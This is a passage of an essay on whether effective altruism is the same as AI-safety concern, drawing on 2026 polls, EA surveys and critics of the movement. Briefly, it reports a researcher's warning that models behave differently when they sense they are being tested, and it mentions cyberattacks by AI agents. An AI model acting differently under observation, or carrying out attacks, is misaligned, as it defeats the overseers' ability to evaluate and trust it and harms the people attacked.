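The respondents chose to take part, so the survey is an imperfect guide to the whole movement. It may also understate the overlap with AI safety, because people who stopped calling themselves effective altruists to work on AI have little reason to answer. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post on the movement's forum, reports that some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade as the AI safety movement grew. The post, which began as a memo for a meeting called the Meta Coordination Forum, proposes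 that effective altruists work on other problems that advanced AI might bring, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. This proposal assumes that effective altruism and AI safety have become separate enough to need different plans.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Robinson's job is to improve the movement's reputation, but his claim about money fits the large sums the movement gives to malaria charities. Money is still an incomplete measure, because a malaria charity can use $100 million without attracting attention in Washington, while a much smaller grant can pay several people to talk to legislators about AI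 every week.

Working on AI safety doesn't commit someone to a particular forecast about AI. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who attended the movement's 2017 conference in California, argues that the movement is being judged by its loudest minority. She says many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. If she is right, the public heard mainly from the members who were most frightened of AI. She also complains that much of the movement stayed silent while the Trump administration attacked it.

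### Concern about AI outside the movement

The movement's surveys show how many effective altruists care about AI. The critics' claim also depends on how many of the people who care about AI are effective altruists, which the surveys can't measure because they don't reach people outside the movement.

Some of the best-known people who fear AI made their reputations outside effective altruism. Fortune (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both supported California's SB 1047. In September 2026 Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable, warned that pacing development would not be enough. He said models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Hashim and colleagues, who quoted him,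 also reported that Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who share no obvious ideology, were urging their parties to give AI more attention.

Any of these people could have picked up the worry from effective altruists, or from writers the movement funded, without joining the movement, just as many people who worry about pollution have never joined an environmental group.

By September 2026, the worry had spread to most Americans. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The British firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought this outcome "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

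By a rough calculation, effective altruists could make up only a small share of the Americans who saw at least a moderate risk. The United States has about 260 million adults, and 63 per cent of them is about 164 million. If there were 200,000 effective altruists, more than a hundred times the number who answered the 2024 questions, and all of them were in this group, they would make up about one in 800 of it.

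About half of the poll's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful. The public can be wrong about the leaders' sincerity, but Trump's view that the whole alarm is a hoax was clearly not the common one.

Other polls found different levels of concern, partly because they asked different questions:

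| Poll | When published or conducted | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac University | 30 September 2026 | 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival |
| AP-NORC | 8 October 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

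It is easier to call oneself "concerned" about extinction than to call it "likely", which may explain much of the gap between 27 and 73 per cent, and timing may explain some of it too. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the survey in the first row, which took place three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation. Politico's took place the week after it. But more than a quarter of voters in the earlier survey already expected extinction, before September's publicity.

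Forlini cites the Politico figure as a sign that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. The poll can't show this, because a single poll can't measure change, and its three days of interviews began just before Trump's posts of 14 September and ended the day after.

The polls also suggest that much of this concern is shallow. Jain found that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not rank it among their two most important issues. Only 6 per cent ranked it that high. In a later poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, AI came 22nd among voters' concerns. People who were sure that AI would soon cause extinction would presumably rank it higher, so many respondents were probably expressing unease more than a firm prediction.

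The public's worries also differ from the movement's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Brian O'Neill as saying that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The poll also found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reported the AP-NORC figure, shows that a majority wanted a slower pace. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development, not stop it, and were hopeful about AI's contribution to science.

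### People who want limits on AI and distrust effective altruism

Several of effective altruism's harshest critics want strong limits on AI, which suggests that the movement and AI safety are not the same thing.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms AI does to people now, attacked effective altruism almost a year before the board crisis. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement's ideology was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of" safety. Khosla, by contrast, later accused effective altruists of delaying AI's benefits.

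Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, wants AI regulated in the dull, bureaucratic way that governments regulate aircraft. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines drone regulation without aviation engineers. The public instead pays new graduates and eccentric bloggers huge sums to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out humanity. The joke is about which experts society funds and which risks they study. The comparison with dogs is harder to defend after the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, but Greenwood's preference for experienced regulators doesn't depend on whether the remote risks are real.

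AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated systems, says it takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously as well as present ones. But it argues that "superintelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" get too much attention, which makes AI harder to govern. On this view, someone can believe AI is dangerous and still think effective altruists have directed attention to the wrong part of the problem.

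Another critic, Dan Hendrycks, runs an organisation that the movement funded, which suggests that its funding does not determine what recipients believe. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers, he argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, so those who think AIs could have much better lives than people might accept a future in which AIs replace us.

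In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the same site on 19 November, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. He wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

Williams's charge conflicts with that of Khosla and Andreessen, who described people who were holding AI back, whereas he describes people too involved with the industry to do so. Much in the movement's record supports him, since its largest funder once backed OpenAI and its followers work at all three leading laboratories. If Torres is right about Anthropic's share sale, the movement will also benefit when an AI company becomes more valuable.

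Critics described effective altruism both as opposed to AI progress and as tied to an AI company, Anthropic. Each description can be true of some people in the movement, which includes staff at AI companies and campaigners who want those companies stopped, but they can't both describe the movement as a whole. Evidence of ties to Anthropic weakens the accusation that the movement opposes progress. It strengthens Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture, because a company can build AI quickly and still want rules that hurt its rivals.

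Ties to the AI industry are not enough evidence that effective altruists are willing to hand the future to AI. In the 2024 survey, respondents were on average mildly sceptical that most of the future's value will come from the experiences of digital minds. Respondents disagreed on this, and the survey had no question about whether AI should replace humanity. But the result suggests that the utilitarians who worry Hendrycks hold a minority view in the movement. The idea of machines succeeding humans also has supporters in e/acc, which is usually presented as opposed to effective altruism.

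### Warnings as a test of party loyalty

People who build AI had begun to worry that effective altruism was being confused with concern about AI safety. Basu reported in September 2026 that people inside AI laboratories feared that warnings of catastrophe would become "coded as anti-Trump politics", so that a person's view of AI safety would show which party they supported. An engineer who reported a dangerous fault might then seem to be taking a political side. Forlini also reported a worry that attacks on effective altruism could destroy the common ground forming on AI rules.

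Voters had not yet divided in that way. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 60 per cent of Trump's voters. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters supported. Hashim and colleagues found that Republican candidates in close races also departed from Trump's position. Mike Rogers, who was running for the Senate, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins wanted to balance its promise with its risks. Even Vice President JD Vance, who rejected the companies' requests for regulation, told them to stop if they were building Frankenstein.
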